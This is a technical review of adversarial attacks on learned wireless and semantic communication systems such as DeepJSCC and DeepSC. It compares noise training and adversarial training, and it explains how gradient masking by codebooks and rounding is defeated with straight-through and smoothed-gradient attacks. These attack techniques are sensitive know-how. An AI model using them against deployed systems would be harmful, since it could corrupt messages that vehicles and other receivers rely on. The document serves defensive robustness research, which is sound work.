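Low distortion under noise limits only the sum of the squared singular values, averaged over messages, whereas *G* depends on the largest singular value. The noise penalty that Park and colleagues add to training also limits only a sum. Suppose DeepJSCC rebuilds pictures with a PSNR of 28 dB when the channel's SNR is 12 dB, so *D*₀ is about 4.9. Even if noise causes all of this error, the averaged sum of squared singular values can't exceed 4.9/0.063, or about 77. One decoder might reach that sum with 768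 singular values of 0.32, and another with a single value of 8.8 and zeros elsewhere. Random noise would affect both equally. By the first inequality above, an attacker would need an energy of at least 580 to push the first decoder to the target, but the guaranteed minimum for the second is only 0.76. A real decoder would fall somewhere between these extremes.

Training also covers only the changes that noise is likely to make. Noise at 12 dB has a standard deviation of 0.25 in any one direction, so it almost never moves a message by more than 1 in that direction. An attacker with the same total energy as the noise can put all of it into one direction and move the message by 6.96, or 28 standard deviations. Even if the decoder has learned to be smooth near the messages it usually receives, its output may change sharply further out.

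The last line of the proof also drops the term for the error that would remain without noise, and the paper doesn't explain why. DeepJSCC compresses 3,072 values into 768 numbers, so its pictures would be imperfect even over a perfect channel. If they had a PSNR of 30 dB there, restoring the term would lower the guarantee for *G* = 1 from 8.3 to 7.1. An engineer can avoid this problem by measuring *D*₀ and using the first inequality directly. If the measured *D*₀ were 4.9, as supposed above, the guarantee would be about 58/*G*², which is stronger than the paper's own bound for *G* = 1. However, the engineer would also need *G*, and the paper gives no value for its trained decoders.

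The best support for the claim that noisy training protects the message comes from outside wireless research. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) studied systems that reconstruct a signal from a noisy measurement. For the simple problem of denoising a signal with a linear estimator, they proved that adding the right amount of random noise in training gives the best possible defence against the worst ℓ2 attack. The best estimator keeps only the directions in which the signal can lie and shrinks the result towards zero. Suppose the signal has an energy of 1 and the noise in those directions has an energy of 0.1. Without an attacker, the estimator should multiply the measurement by 0.91. Against an attack with an energy of 0.25, it should multiply by 0.75, which raises the error on clean measurements from 0.091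 to 0.118. Training produces this factor if the designer raises the noise energy from 0.1 to about 0.33.

The last figure matters for DeepJSCC because, although the channel's own noise gives some protection, the best defence here requires more than three times as much noise in training as the system meets in use. The protection should also be weaker in systems trained for clean channels. Noise at 20 dB has less than a sixth of its power at 12 dB, so the sum of squared singular values could be more than six times as large for the same distortion.

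Krainovic and colleagues also trained neural networks to restore images. When the task was to remove noise, networks trained with extra noise were as robust as adversarially trained ones and took about as long to train as ordinary networks. For sharpening blurred pictures and reconstructing medical scans from incomplete data, extra noise helped, but adversarial training did better. In theory, training with extra noise is optimal only when the measurement preserves all the signal's directions equally well. DeepJSCC's decoder has to reverse a learned compression as well as remove noise, so it is unlikely to meet that condition exactly. For classifiers, the researchers describe the earlier evidence as mixed and cite a re-examination of one such method that found its gains small compared with those of adversarial training.

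Training against the worst case limits *G* more directly. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that systems trained with one fixed noise model perform poorly when the noise changes. It proposes training against the worst noise distribution within a set range, and its bound on the resulting error includes a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Training DeepJSCC this way would make smoothness an explicit goal rather than a hoped-for side effect. Zhang, Liang and colleagues similarly warn that small differences between training and deployment conditions can distort the decoded meaning.

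### Attacks built for each system

Zhang, Shao and colleagues sent CIFAR-10 pictures through a classical system and DeepJSCC, giving both the same bandwidth and transmit power. The classical system compressed the pictures with BPG, a modern image format, and protected them with an LDPC code. DeepJSCC used a convolutional network trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data to minimize squared error.

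In an LDPC code, each parity check requires a certain group of transmitted bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver estimates how likely each bit is to be 0 or 1, then passes these estimates back and forth between bits and checks until every check is satisfied. If this takes too many rounds, the receiver declares a failure.

Gradient attacks don't work directly on this process, so the team designed a "vulnerable set" attack. Before transmission, it scores each bit by how many other bits it can influence through a shared check, how many short loops in the code it belongs to, and how weakly the checks constrain it. Short loops matter because an error that travels around one returns to the same bit and looks like independent confirmation. The highest-scoring bits, between 5% and 30% of the total, receive ten times the usual weight. During transmission, the attack repeatedly nudges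 the received symbols towards the points where the receiver's estimates of their bits are least certain, until decoding fails.

The attack on DeepJSCC was simpler. Like PGD, it took gradient steps, each moving the received signal a distance of 0.1, but it had no fixed budget and continued until the distortion reached the target.

For images at 12 dB, the attacker needed a power of about 0.0075 against the classical system and 0.11 against DeepJSCC, or 14 times as much. The classical system used QPSK, which carries two bits per symbol, with a code in which one bit in six is redundant. Another attack, trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to inject noise, needed 0.022 against the same classical system, about three times as much as the first attack, which exploits the structure of the code.

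The second task was channel feedback to a base station with 32 antennas, which uses the measurements to aim its signal. To cause an error of 2.5% of the data's energy at 10 dB, the attacker needed about 0.031 against the classical system and 0.5 against the learned one, 16 times as much. DeepJSCC was harder to attack at every SNR tested, but the ratios of 14 and 16 are at the upper end of those the team found.

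The paper defines attack power as total energy, but these figures are probably averages per transmitted number. A total energy of 0.0075 could hardly flip a single bit, since moving a typical QPSK value across the decision boundary takes at least 0.5. A total of 0.11 would also be far below the 8.3 guaranteed for *G* = 1. If the figures are averages, the totals for pictures are about 5.8 and 84. Both lie between 0.76 and 580, the guarantees for the two extreme decoders. DeepJSCC's performance under noise alone therefore could not have predicted which system would resist attack better.

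### How much the ratios depend on the test

Classical decoding either works or collapses, so an attacker must cause a complete failure to do any harm, whereas DeepJSCC's images get worse gradually. The 15 dB target therefore favours DeepJSCC, because it counts only severe damage. At 15 dB, a typical pixel value is off by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 45 of the 255 brightness steps.

A stricter target could change the result. If DeepJSCC's clean pictures again have a PSNR of 28 dB, and the attack counts as successful once this falls to 25 dB, the lower bound on attack power drops from 58/*G*² to 0.83/*G*², a factor of 70. If the actual attack power fell by as much, an attack on DeepJSCC would need about a fifth of the power needed to make the classical system fail completely. Tests at several targets would show whether this happens, which the bound can't do.

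The classical failure is also easier to notice because the parity checks fail, while DeepJSCC outputs a picture whether or not the message was corrupted. A vehicle that receives no message can slow down as a precaution, but it has no reason to do so if it receives a convincing false picture.

Pixel error can also be low when the most important part of a picture is lost. Replacing the distant pedestrian from the earlier examples with asphalt causes a total squared error of 96, while a PSNR of 15 dB for the roadside camera's picture corresponds to about 4,760. The picture without the pedestrian would have a PSNR of 32 dB and count as almost undamaged, even though the attack had succeeded. An attacker who only wanted to remove the pedestrian might need far less power than the paper's figures suggest, but the experiments didn't test for this.

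The attacks also may not have found the least power that works against either system, because they all stop at their first success instead of looking for a smaller disturbance. The attack on DeepJSCC beat an adapted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but that version also stopped on reaching the target. Better attacks could lower the 0.11, the 0.0075 or both, so the true ratio could be smaller or larger than 14.

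It is doubtful that the two systems used equal bandwidth in the antenna test. The classical system keeps 256 coefficients at 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits in total. Even with the least redundant code and four bits per symbol, sending them takes about 614 symbols, compared with 256 for DeepJSCC. If the reported powers are averages per symbol, the 16-fold difference in power becomes at most a 7-fold difference in total energy.

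The finding about LDPC codes still holds. These codes routinely correct the channel noise at 12 dB, yet an attack with only about 12% of that noise's power succeeded against them. Engineers designed the codes for random noise, and the experiments show that their success against it is weak evidence of how they handle a crafted signal. Claiming that learned systems are more fragile than classical ones therefore requires testing the classical ones with attacks designed for them.

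### Noise-trained decoders that failed

The older evidence against learned systems falls short of that standard. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, compared small learned systems with a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The learned systems also sent four bits in seven uses of the channel, and without an attack they made about as many errors as the Hamming code. Sadeghi and Larsson then designed a disturbance with a quarter of the signal's power, for an attacker who didn't know the message, the target network's weights or the exact timing. Under this attack, the learned system made more errors than the Hamming code, and more than it did under random jamming of equal power.

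However, the researchers had computed the disturbance on another neural network. As one would expect of an attack not designed for the Hamming code, it affected that code about as much as random jamming did. The comparison shows that training with channel noise had not made these learned decoders safe. But it has the fault that Zhang, Shao and colleagues criticize, so it does not show that the classical code would survive an attack designed for it.

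In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in much newer networks. They studied ECCT and CrossMPT, two Transformers that replace the usual decoder for codes such as LDPC. Both had been trained on random noise at SNRs from 2 to 8 dB. For one short code at 6 dB, CrossMPT normally failed on one block in 50,000. A PGD attack raised this to one in 26, and a random change of the same size to only one in 9,800. The team describes the allowed change as a thousandth of the signal's energy, but its formula limits the change's length to a thousandth of the signal's length, which would make its energy a millionth.

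They also computed attacks on ECCT and applied them to other decoders. For a longer LDPC code at 6 dB, the average number of blocks per failure was:

| Decoder | No attack | Random change | PGD attack computed for ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (learned) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (learned) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

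The attack carried over from one learned decoder to the other but did little to the classical ones. However, it was not designed for classical decoders, and the vulnerable set attack might have done them much more damage. The results for the learned decoders are harder to dismiss. If training on random noise made a decoder smooth in every direction, ECCT and CrossMPT should have been smooth too.

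One explanation is that decoders that choose between bits have a different task from DeepJSCC. DeepJSCC is trained to keep squared error low, so its output should change gradually as the message changes. A decoder that chooses between bits must switch its answer at some boundary, and training rewards it for being certain on each side. Semantic systems that send only what a decision requires, such as the camera's 16 numbers, resemble these decoders in that respect. If this explanation is right, noise training protects a picture better than it protects a yes-or-no answer. No study has yet compared the two with the same encoder, channel and attack.

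Researchers have continued to find weaknesses in learned links for ordinary data. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, searched for harmful signals with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates. Their attacks substantially reduced reliability in every setting tested. A genetic algorithm doesn't rely on gradients, so it would be a useful check on the attack against DeepJSCC, whose decoder contains layers in which gradients can almost vanish.

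### Replies so far

The same dispute in medical imaging suggests that the answer depends heavily on who designs the attack. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes a comparison in which neural networks and classical methods were both vulnerable to attacks designed for them. It also cites theoretical work that favours classical methods and a study that found neural networks resilient, which conflicts with the paper's own results. It concludes that most research supports classical methods but that the field has no consensus.

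No independent team appears to have repeated Zhang, Shao and colleagues' comparison by December 2026. The closest thing to a reply came in October, when Fallahreyhani and colleagues cited the paper for the point that resistance to random noise is different from explicit protection against an attacker who adapts. They did not test a classical system, so their results neither confirm nor refute the ratios. But their crafted signal had a tenth of the sender's power, close to the 0.11 in the March experiments, and adding defences to training on a noisy channel still helped a great deal. Over a fading channel, defences at both the sender and the receiver raised the PSNR under this attack by up to about 10.8 dB, which cut the squared error to about a twelfth.

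## Does the answer depend on where the attack enters?

Experiments suggesting that learned systems are robust mostly attacked them at a different point from experiments suggesting that they are fragile. Zhang, Shao and colleagues disturbed the received signal, after encoding, and found DeepJSCC up to 14 to 16 times harder to disrupt than a classical link. Much of the evidence for fragility comes from attacks on the picture or sentence before encoding. Both findings could be correct if training on a noisy channel protects the decoder from changes to the encoded message but does not stop the encoder from turning a crafted input into the wrong message.

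Slim and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they attacked and defended one text system, DeepSC, at three points inside the sending device: the embeddings, the encoder output after the three Transformer layers, and the bottleneck of 16 numbers per token.

The team trained its models with channel noise at SNRs between 5 and 10 dB. The main results are for an SNR of 9 dB and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.3 at every point of attack.

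### Predicting the damage from the gradient

For each point, the team first calculated a "damage budget", the most that an attack could raise the loss if the loss were a straight line. As in FGSM, the worst change moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, so a gradient *g* gives a predicted rise of

*s* = ε(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|) = ε‖*g*‖₁.

The rise of 0.071 predicted in the earlier FGSM example was a damage budget of this kind. An engineer can calculate such a budget from clean sentences without building an attack.

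The damage budget was largest at the encoder output, smaller at the embeddings and smallest at the bottleneck. The attacks did harm in the same order. On European Parliament debates over a channel with random noise, the undefended system's BLEU-1 score fell from about 1.00 without an attack to about 0.10 under attack at the encoder output, 0.71 at the embeddings and 0.96 at the bottleneck. Three points can be ranked in only six ways, so one correct ranking is modest support for the method.

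The ranking also depends on the scale of each layer's numbers. If an engineer doubles every number at the encoder output and halves the weights that multiply them, the system still produces the same output for every sentence. But each gradient entry is now half as large, so an attack with ε = 0.3 does only as much harm as one with ε = 0.15 did before. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of the typical size of each layer's numbers would make the comparison fairer.

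### Why the bottleneck held

Slim and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck protects the message by leaving the attacker fewer numbers to change. A full block of 40 tokens has 5,120 numbers at the embeddings and at the encoder output, but only 640 at the bottleneck. If the gradient entries were equally large at all three points, the damage budget at the bottleneck would be an eighth of the budget at either of the other two.

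Noise training could also explain the result. The training noise had a power between 0.10 and 0.32 per number, and the attack had 0.09, so the decoder had already been trained on stronger disturbances, though in random directions. This fits the argument of Zhang, Shao and colleagues, but every model in the study had both a bottleneck and noisy training, so the results cannot separate their effects.

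Whatever the cause, the protection has a limit. In *SignDeepSC*, by some of the same researchers, a PGD attack on DeepSC's transmitted signal with ε = 0.7 reduced the undefended system's BLEU-4 score from 0.739 to 0.033 at an SNR of 12 dB. BLEU-4 is a stricter measure, which explains part of the contrast with 0.96, but the attack was also much stronger. Its power can reach 0.49 per number, nearly eight times that of the channel noise at 12 dB if the signal has an average power of 1.

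Noise training can make the decoder tolerate small changes in what it receives, but it does not stop small changes made earlier from growing before they reach the decoder. The attack on the encoder output reduced BLEU to 0.10, even though it had to pass through the same bottleneck and the same noise-trained decoder. A change of 0.3 in each of 5,120 numbers has an ℓ2 length of 21.5, compared with 7.6 for the same change in 640 numbers. The layers between the encoder output and the decoder can preserve or magnify the part of this change that matters, so the decoder may receive a far larger disturbance than noise ever caused in training.

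### Training protects later layers better than earlier ones

Slim and colleagues then trained separate models against PGD at each point, weighting the losses on clean and attacked sentences equally. The table shows the undefended scores on the European debates and how much they changed after training against attacks at the embeddings or the encoder output.

| | No attack | Attack on embeddings | Attack on encoder output | Attack on bottleneck |
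|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU without a defence | about 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Change after training at the embeddings | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 | −0.073 |
| Change after training at the encoder output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 | no meaningful gain |

Training at the embeddings was the better choice even against attacks on the encoder output. It improved scores under those attacks more than training at the encoder output did, and lowered scores on clean sentences by only a third as much. If attacked and clean scores are weighted by how often each case occurs, training at the embeddings raises the average score once attacks on the encoder output affect about one message in eight. Training at the encoder output does so at about one in three. The loss of 0.073 under attack at the bottleneck is close to the loss of 0.086 on clean sentences, so it probably reflects a general loss of accuracy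 and not a new weakness.

Training at the encoder output made the system much easier to attack through its embeddings. The score under that attack fell from 0.71 to about 0.27, and on British parliamentary debates it fell by more, 0.587. Training at the bottleneck had almost no downside, but it raised the score by at most 0.021 under the attack it was meant to stop, because that attack did little harm even without the training.

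The order of the layers explains part of this pattern. A change to the embeddings passes through every later layer, so training on such changes prepares all of them. A change at the encoder output bypasses the three Transformer layers, so training on it doesn't prepare them for altered embeddings. This explains why training at the encoder output fails to protect against attacks on the embeddings, but not why it leaves the system doing worse than one with no defence.

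Amplification might explain this, and Slim and colleagues propose testing whether it does. Suppose the encoder receives two embedding values, a strong 1 and a weak 0.1, and the decoder answers correctly if the encoder's outputs have a positive sum. If the encoder passes both values on unchanged, an attacker who lowers each by 0.3, either before or after the encoder, reduces the sum from 1.1 to 0.5, and the answer stays correct. Training against attacks on the encoder output favors larger outputs, because a change of 0.3 then matters less. The encoder might learn to multiply the weak value by ten, making its outputs 1 and 1. The same attack on the outputs then reduces the sum from 2 to 1.4, which is further from zero than the earlier 0.5. But an attack on the embeddings turns the weak value into −0.2, which the encoder multiplies to −2, so the sum is 0.7 − 2 = −1.3 and the answer is wrong.

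Research on image classifiers supports only part of this pattern. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different parts of image networks and traced their weakness to the early layers that extract simple features. Retraining only the later layers did not make the networks robust, much as training at DeepSC's encoder output did not protect its embeddings. But Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that networks hardened at the input remained highly vulnerable to small changes in their inner layers. Hardening at the input therefore does not always protect later layers, and DeepSC's large gain of 0.615 may depend on its architecture or the relative scale of its layers.

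Fallahreyhani and colleagues found that training on attacked pictures also gave limited protection against a crafted signal added to the radio transmission after encoding. In their energy study, this training raised accuracy under the strongest radio attack from 0.19 to only 0.33. The closest equivalent in DeepSC is an attack on the bottleneck, and training at the embeddings did not help against it.

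Slim and colleagues also trained a joint defence, which computes separate PGD attacks on the embeddings and the encoder output for each batch. Compared with training against encoder-output attacks alone, it kept most of the benefit against those attacks and greatly reduced the harm under embedding attacks. But training against embedding attacks alone already helped against both kinds of attack, so it is the appropriate baseline for the joint defence, which needs about twice as many attack steps in training.

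### Smaller effects over a fading channel

Training against attacks at the encoder output improved performance under those attacks by only 0.155 over a Rayleigh fading channel, compared with 0.537 over a channel with only random noise. The same training reduced performance under embedding attacks, but also by less over the fading channel (0.066, compared with 0.444).

This does not mean that fading makes the system safer. The receiver knows the channel's gain *h* and divides the signal by it, which restores the message but amplifies the noise when *h* is small. In about 10% of blocks, the channel passes less than a tenth of its average power, so the SNR is below −1 dB even though the average is 9 dB. Noise alone garbles many of the sentences in those blocks, which leaves less damage for an attack to add or a defence to prevent.

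Slim and colleagues also found smaller damage budgets under fading. Training on a harsher channel may have made the decoder smoother, as expected from the noise-training argument, or the loss may have changed less because the output was already poor. Comparing models trained on different channels but tested on the same one would show which explanation is correct.

### How strong the attacks were

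PGD normally takes steps much smaller than the budget. Slim and colleagues used a step of 1 with a budget of 0.3, so each update overshot the budget and the projection pulled it back. For example, if a number has already moved by +0.3 and its gradient turns negative, the step takes the change to −0.7 and the projection returns it to −0.3. The attack therefore reaches only the extremes of the permitted range, and its last step can land on a less harmful change than an earlier one. Training used five such steps, and some of the tests used only three.

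A more careful attack could lower any of the scores. The score at the encoder output is already 0.10, so lowering it further would not change the finding that this point is fragile. The 0.96 at the bottleneck and the 0.64 after training at the encoder output are less certain, because an attack with smaller steps might find changes that the large jumps missed.

The attacker also needs access inside the sending device, and with that much control it might be easier to replace the whole message. The results at these points are therefore more useful for locating weaknesses than for estimating how often real attacks would succeed. They also come from a single small model, and Slim and colleagues expect the bottleneck's protection to vary with how much it compresses.

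### Whether a protected message protects the decision

A vehicle needs a faithful message only to help it make the right decision. Sagduyu and colleagues trained their digit system to avoid both recognition errors and pixel errors, but a crafted picture still reduced its accuracy to close to guessing. Slim and colleagues tested decisions with the version of DeepSC that classifies reviews as positive or negative, using about 781 test sentences from each of the SST2 and Yelp collections.

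Three of the four defences failed even on clean sentences. The undefended classifiers got 83% to 88% of these sentences right. Those trained at the embeddings, at the encoder output or at both got only 49% to 50%, which a classifier can achieve by giving the same answer every time. Only the version trained at the bottleneck still worked, with 84% to 89% accuracy.

Accuracy near 50% could also come from a classifier that varies its answers but guesses badly, so the team looked inside the encoder. They averaged its output over the words of each sentence and calculated the Fisher ratio,

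*F* = ‖*μ*₊ − *μ*₋‖² / (Tr *Σ*₊ + Tr *Σ*₋).

Here *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average vectors for positive and negative sentences, and each Tr *Σ* is the total variance within one class. If a single number averaged 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, with a variance of 1 in each class, *F* would be 4/2 = 2. *F* was between 1.6 and 3.4 in the working models but below 0.001 in the failed ones, so in those the encoder itself no longer separated the classes.

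A low *F* and chance-level accuracy together make a constant output by far the most likely explanation. A low *F* alone would not prove it. If positive sentences clustered at 3 and −3 and negative ones at 0, the averages would be equal and *F* would be zero, but a classifier could easily tell them apart.

Such a classifier can look robust if a study reports only how much accuracy an attack removes. For example, a roadside camera that always sends "clear" loses no accuracy under attack because it never detects anyone, even on clean inputs.

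The training loss helps to explain the collapse. A classifier that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every sentence, attacked or not. Suppose a working classifier has a loss of 0.3 on clean sentences. With equal weights, its average loss exceeds 0.69 once its loss on attacked sentences passes 1.09, meaning it gives the correct answer a probability below about 0.34. If the attack can push the probability below that, training can reduce the loss by making the classifier ignore the sentence. With four classes, the probability would have to fall below about 0.08. A text decoder that ignored the message would have to guess among thousands of words, so its loss would be far higher. This fits Slim and colleagues' conjecture that at least four classes, or a budget of 0.1 or less, would prevent the collapse.

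But this reasoning doesn't fully explain why training at the encoder output failed. Attacks there left the undefended classifier close to its clean accuracy, so weights that handle both clean and attacked sentences probably exist, but training did not find them. Early in training, when the encoder barely separates the classes, a change of 0.3 in every number in its output may hide the small difference between them, and the classifier may settle on giving every sentence the same answer before learning anything better.

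A similar collapse has occurred in image classifiers, where hardening the network in stages may have fixed it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that adversarial training on MNIST stopped working at budgets above about 0.35. But when a network already hardened at 0.3 was trained for five more passes through the data at 0.4, it classified 90% of pictures correctly under attacks of that size. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help. Some of this success may be illusory, because training also appeared to work at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker can turn every picture the same grey and no classifier can do better than guess. PGD must have missed the worst attacks there. Still, hardening the review classifier in stages would be an easy way to test whether the task or the training procedure caused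 its collapse.

The classifier that survived was not robust either. When attacked at the embeddings, the version trained at the bottleneck did worse than the undefended one in every test, by 5 to 11 percentage points on SST2 and about 31 on Yelp. Yelp sentences are longer, averaging 21.4 tokens compared with 15.0 for SST2, and each extra token gives the attacker another 128 numbers to alter when trying to change a single decision.

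### Why the order of severity reversed

Attacks on the encoder output did the most harm when DeepSC reconstructed text, but very little when it classified reviews, where nearly all the damage came through the embeddings. This is probably because the encoder output has to distinguish thousands of words in reconstruction but only two classes in classification. A change of 0.3 per number may be enough to turn one word into another but not to change a sentence's class. An attack on the embeddings comes earlier, before the encoder has determined the class.

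*Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) also found that attacking the picture did more damage than attacking an inner layer, this time in image classifiers divided between a mobile device and a server. In a small MNIST network with ε = 0.08, attacking the picture reduced accuracy to 13.5%, while attacking the output of the second layer reduced it to 52.3%.

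They also present a theorem that deeper layers are more robust when attacks cause the same "information distortion". This need not conflict with DeepSC's text results, because the theorem does not compare attacks with equal budgets or equal total damage. Suppose a picture carries 1 bit of information about its class. An attack on the picture removes 0.2 bits, and the layers then lose another 0.3, so 0.5 bits remain. The theorem counts only the 0.3 as distortion. An attack on the inner layer with the same distortion leaves 0.7 bits. The inner layer looks more robust because the theorem leaves out the 0.2 bits that the first attack removed from the picture. The theorem therefore can't predict which point is weaker in a given system, and the experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task.

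### How much of the dispute this resolves

Both sides' central claims can hold because they apply to attacks that enter at different points. DeepSC withstood small changes to the message it transmitted, as expected from the noise-training argument, but was much more vulnerable to changes made before the bottleneck, as expected under the common view. The 2022 codebook study by Hu and colleagues also found that a universal disturbance at the receiver did less harm than changes to the image at the sender. An engineer can therefore accept that noise training helps the decoder and still conclude that the encoder needs its own defence.

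Some of the disagreement remains even when the attacks enter at the same place, because the teams use different standards of comparison. The strongest radio attack in Fallahreyhani and colleagues' energy study and Zhang, Shao and colleagues' attack on DeepJSCC's pictures used similar power, and both did severe damage, although the datasets and channels differed. One team regards the system as vulnerable because its accuracy under attack is low, while the other regards it as robust because a classical link failed at a much lower power.

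To test the reconciliation properly, researchers could train otherwise identical systems, each with a reconstruction decoder and a classifier, under no, moderate and strong channel noise. They would attack each system's input, encoder output and received signal, using many small steps and several random starts. At each point, they would look for the smallest attack, relative to the typical size of the numbers there, that causes a given loss of quality or accuracy. If noise training protects only the decoder, stronger training noise should raise the attack size needed at the received signal but barely change the size needed at the input. If both rise together, noise training also protects the encoder, and the case for hardening it separately is weaker.

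## Do the reported gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

The robustness an experiment measures depends on how well its attack searches for harmful changes. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient is zero or misleading, even if a small harmful change exists. A defence that only spoils the gradient, which is called gradient masking, looks strong in such tests, but an attacker who searches another way can still defeat it.

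### How a codebook hides the gradient

The gradient through a codebook lookup is zero almost everywhere, so every PGD step has length zero and returns the original picture. In the earlier example with two code vectors, the picture with the feature (0.9, 0.1) would pass the test as safe, although a shift of just over 0.57 could change its message from (1, 0), an empty road, to (0, 1), a person.

Ordinary rounding has the same effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that networks with rounded values can seem to resist gradient attacks for this reason alone. An attacker can craft the change on an unrounded copy of the network and use it on the rounded one. Rounding the roadside camera's 16 numbers to 8 bits would therefore give it very little protection.

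For a codebook, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator, which ignores the lookup when computing the gradient. Hu and colleagues use the same estimator in training. For example, if the loss rises with the second number the decoder receives, the attack increases the second number of the feature until the message changes.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) extended this trick to any layer without a useful gradient. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer and uses it only to compute the gradient. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless in the paper's tests. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

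The straight-through estimator ignores where the code vectors lie. A closer substitute blends all of them, giving the vector *e*ⱼ the weight

*w*ⱼ = exp(−‖*h* − *e*ⱼ‖²/τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖*h* − *e*ₖ‖²/τ).

The squared distances from (0.9, 0.1) to the two code vectors are 0.02 and 1.62. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and the second weight rises by about 0.28 per unit increase in the feature's second number. With τ = 0.1, the blend is almost identical to the real lookup, but the second weight's rate of increase falls to about 0.000002, so the gradient nearly vanishes again. Attackers therefore start with a large τ to find a direction, then gradually reduce τ to match the real system.

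### Defences that later attacks broke

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

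The team also found two causes other than non-differentiable layers. Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in a row. They can also vary from run to run when a defence is random, so the attacker has to average them over many runs. Semantic communication has the second problem by nature, because channel noise and fading differ with every transmission. An attack computed with one simulated draw of the noise may not work well on others.

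In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they studied, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, an abrupt choice much like a codebook lookup. Its loss stayed flat over tiny regions of the input and jumped between them. The team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 13.1% and 50.0% in the original paper.

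The second result is worse than what adversarial training achieves alone. If the defence also hides the gradient during training, the inner attack finds few harmful changes, so the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in many defences that were combined with adversarial training. Most hardened semantic encoders also combine adversarial training with another defence.

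Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-examined networks trained with an information bottleneck, some of which had outperformed adversarial training in earlier work without losing clean accuracy (*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*). They first attacked the models using FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, at which no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The bottleneck models did, so FGSM had failed to find the most damaging changes. At a budget of 0.2, PGD with 40 steps and enough random restarts reduced their accuracy to zero.

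On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks scored higher than an adversarially trained one under a standard 20-step PGD test. A stronger set of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero and the best bottleneck model's to 15.8%. Results varied widely between training runs, and the team could not tell whether the bottleneck gave any protection. The most likely explanation for the small losses that Furutanpey and colleagues measured under two of their attacks is therefore that those attacks failed to find effective perturbations.

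Korshunova and colleagues also built a simple problem in which the sign of one strong feature always gives the right answer and a weaker feature is correct 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would send only the strong feature's sign. The trained network used both features, so an attacker could mislead it through the weak one.

### What recent attacks add

The closest recent test of a codebook comes from speech. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed recordings through learned audio codecs before a speech recognizer transcribed them. These codecs use a series of codebooks, each encoding the error left by the one before. Without a codec, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the Whisper recognizer's word error rate from 5% to 77%. When the attacker used the straight-through estimator to compute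 gradients through the codec, the error rate was about 7%.

The search seems to have stalled, since the loss hardly moved during the attack, so this almost complete protection may not be real. An attack with the blended lookup raised the loss much further and caused many more errors, especially in codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed safest under an attack that ignored the codec, but the stronger attack largely removed this advantage. The stronger attack had no restarts and used one schedule for τ throughout, so a better attack might do more damage.

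The straight-through estimator can work, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues used it to break an undefended image tokenizer. Their feature attack does not need the estimator, because it stops before the lookup. A successful attack proves a weakness whatever gradient it used, but we can conclude little from an attack that fails.

Gradients can also disappear in systems with no codebook. Suppose the vehicle's decoder scores "clear" 110 points above "occupied". The probability of "occupied" is then e⁻¹¹⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero because it is too small to store. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to this probability, so it becomes zero too. The attacker can avoid this by optimising the difference between the scores directly. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in networks for reading ballots, and a modified loss based on score differences solved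 the problem. A decoder that makes confident yes-or-no decisions could easily have the same fault.

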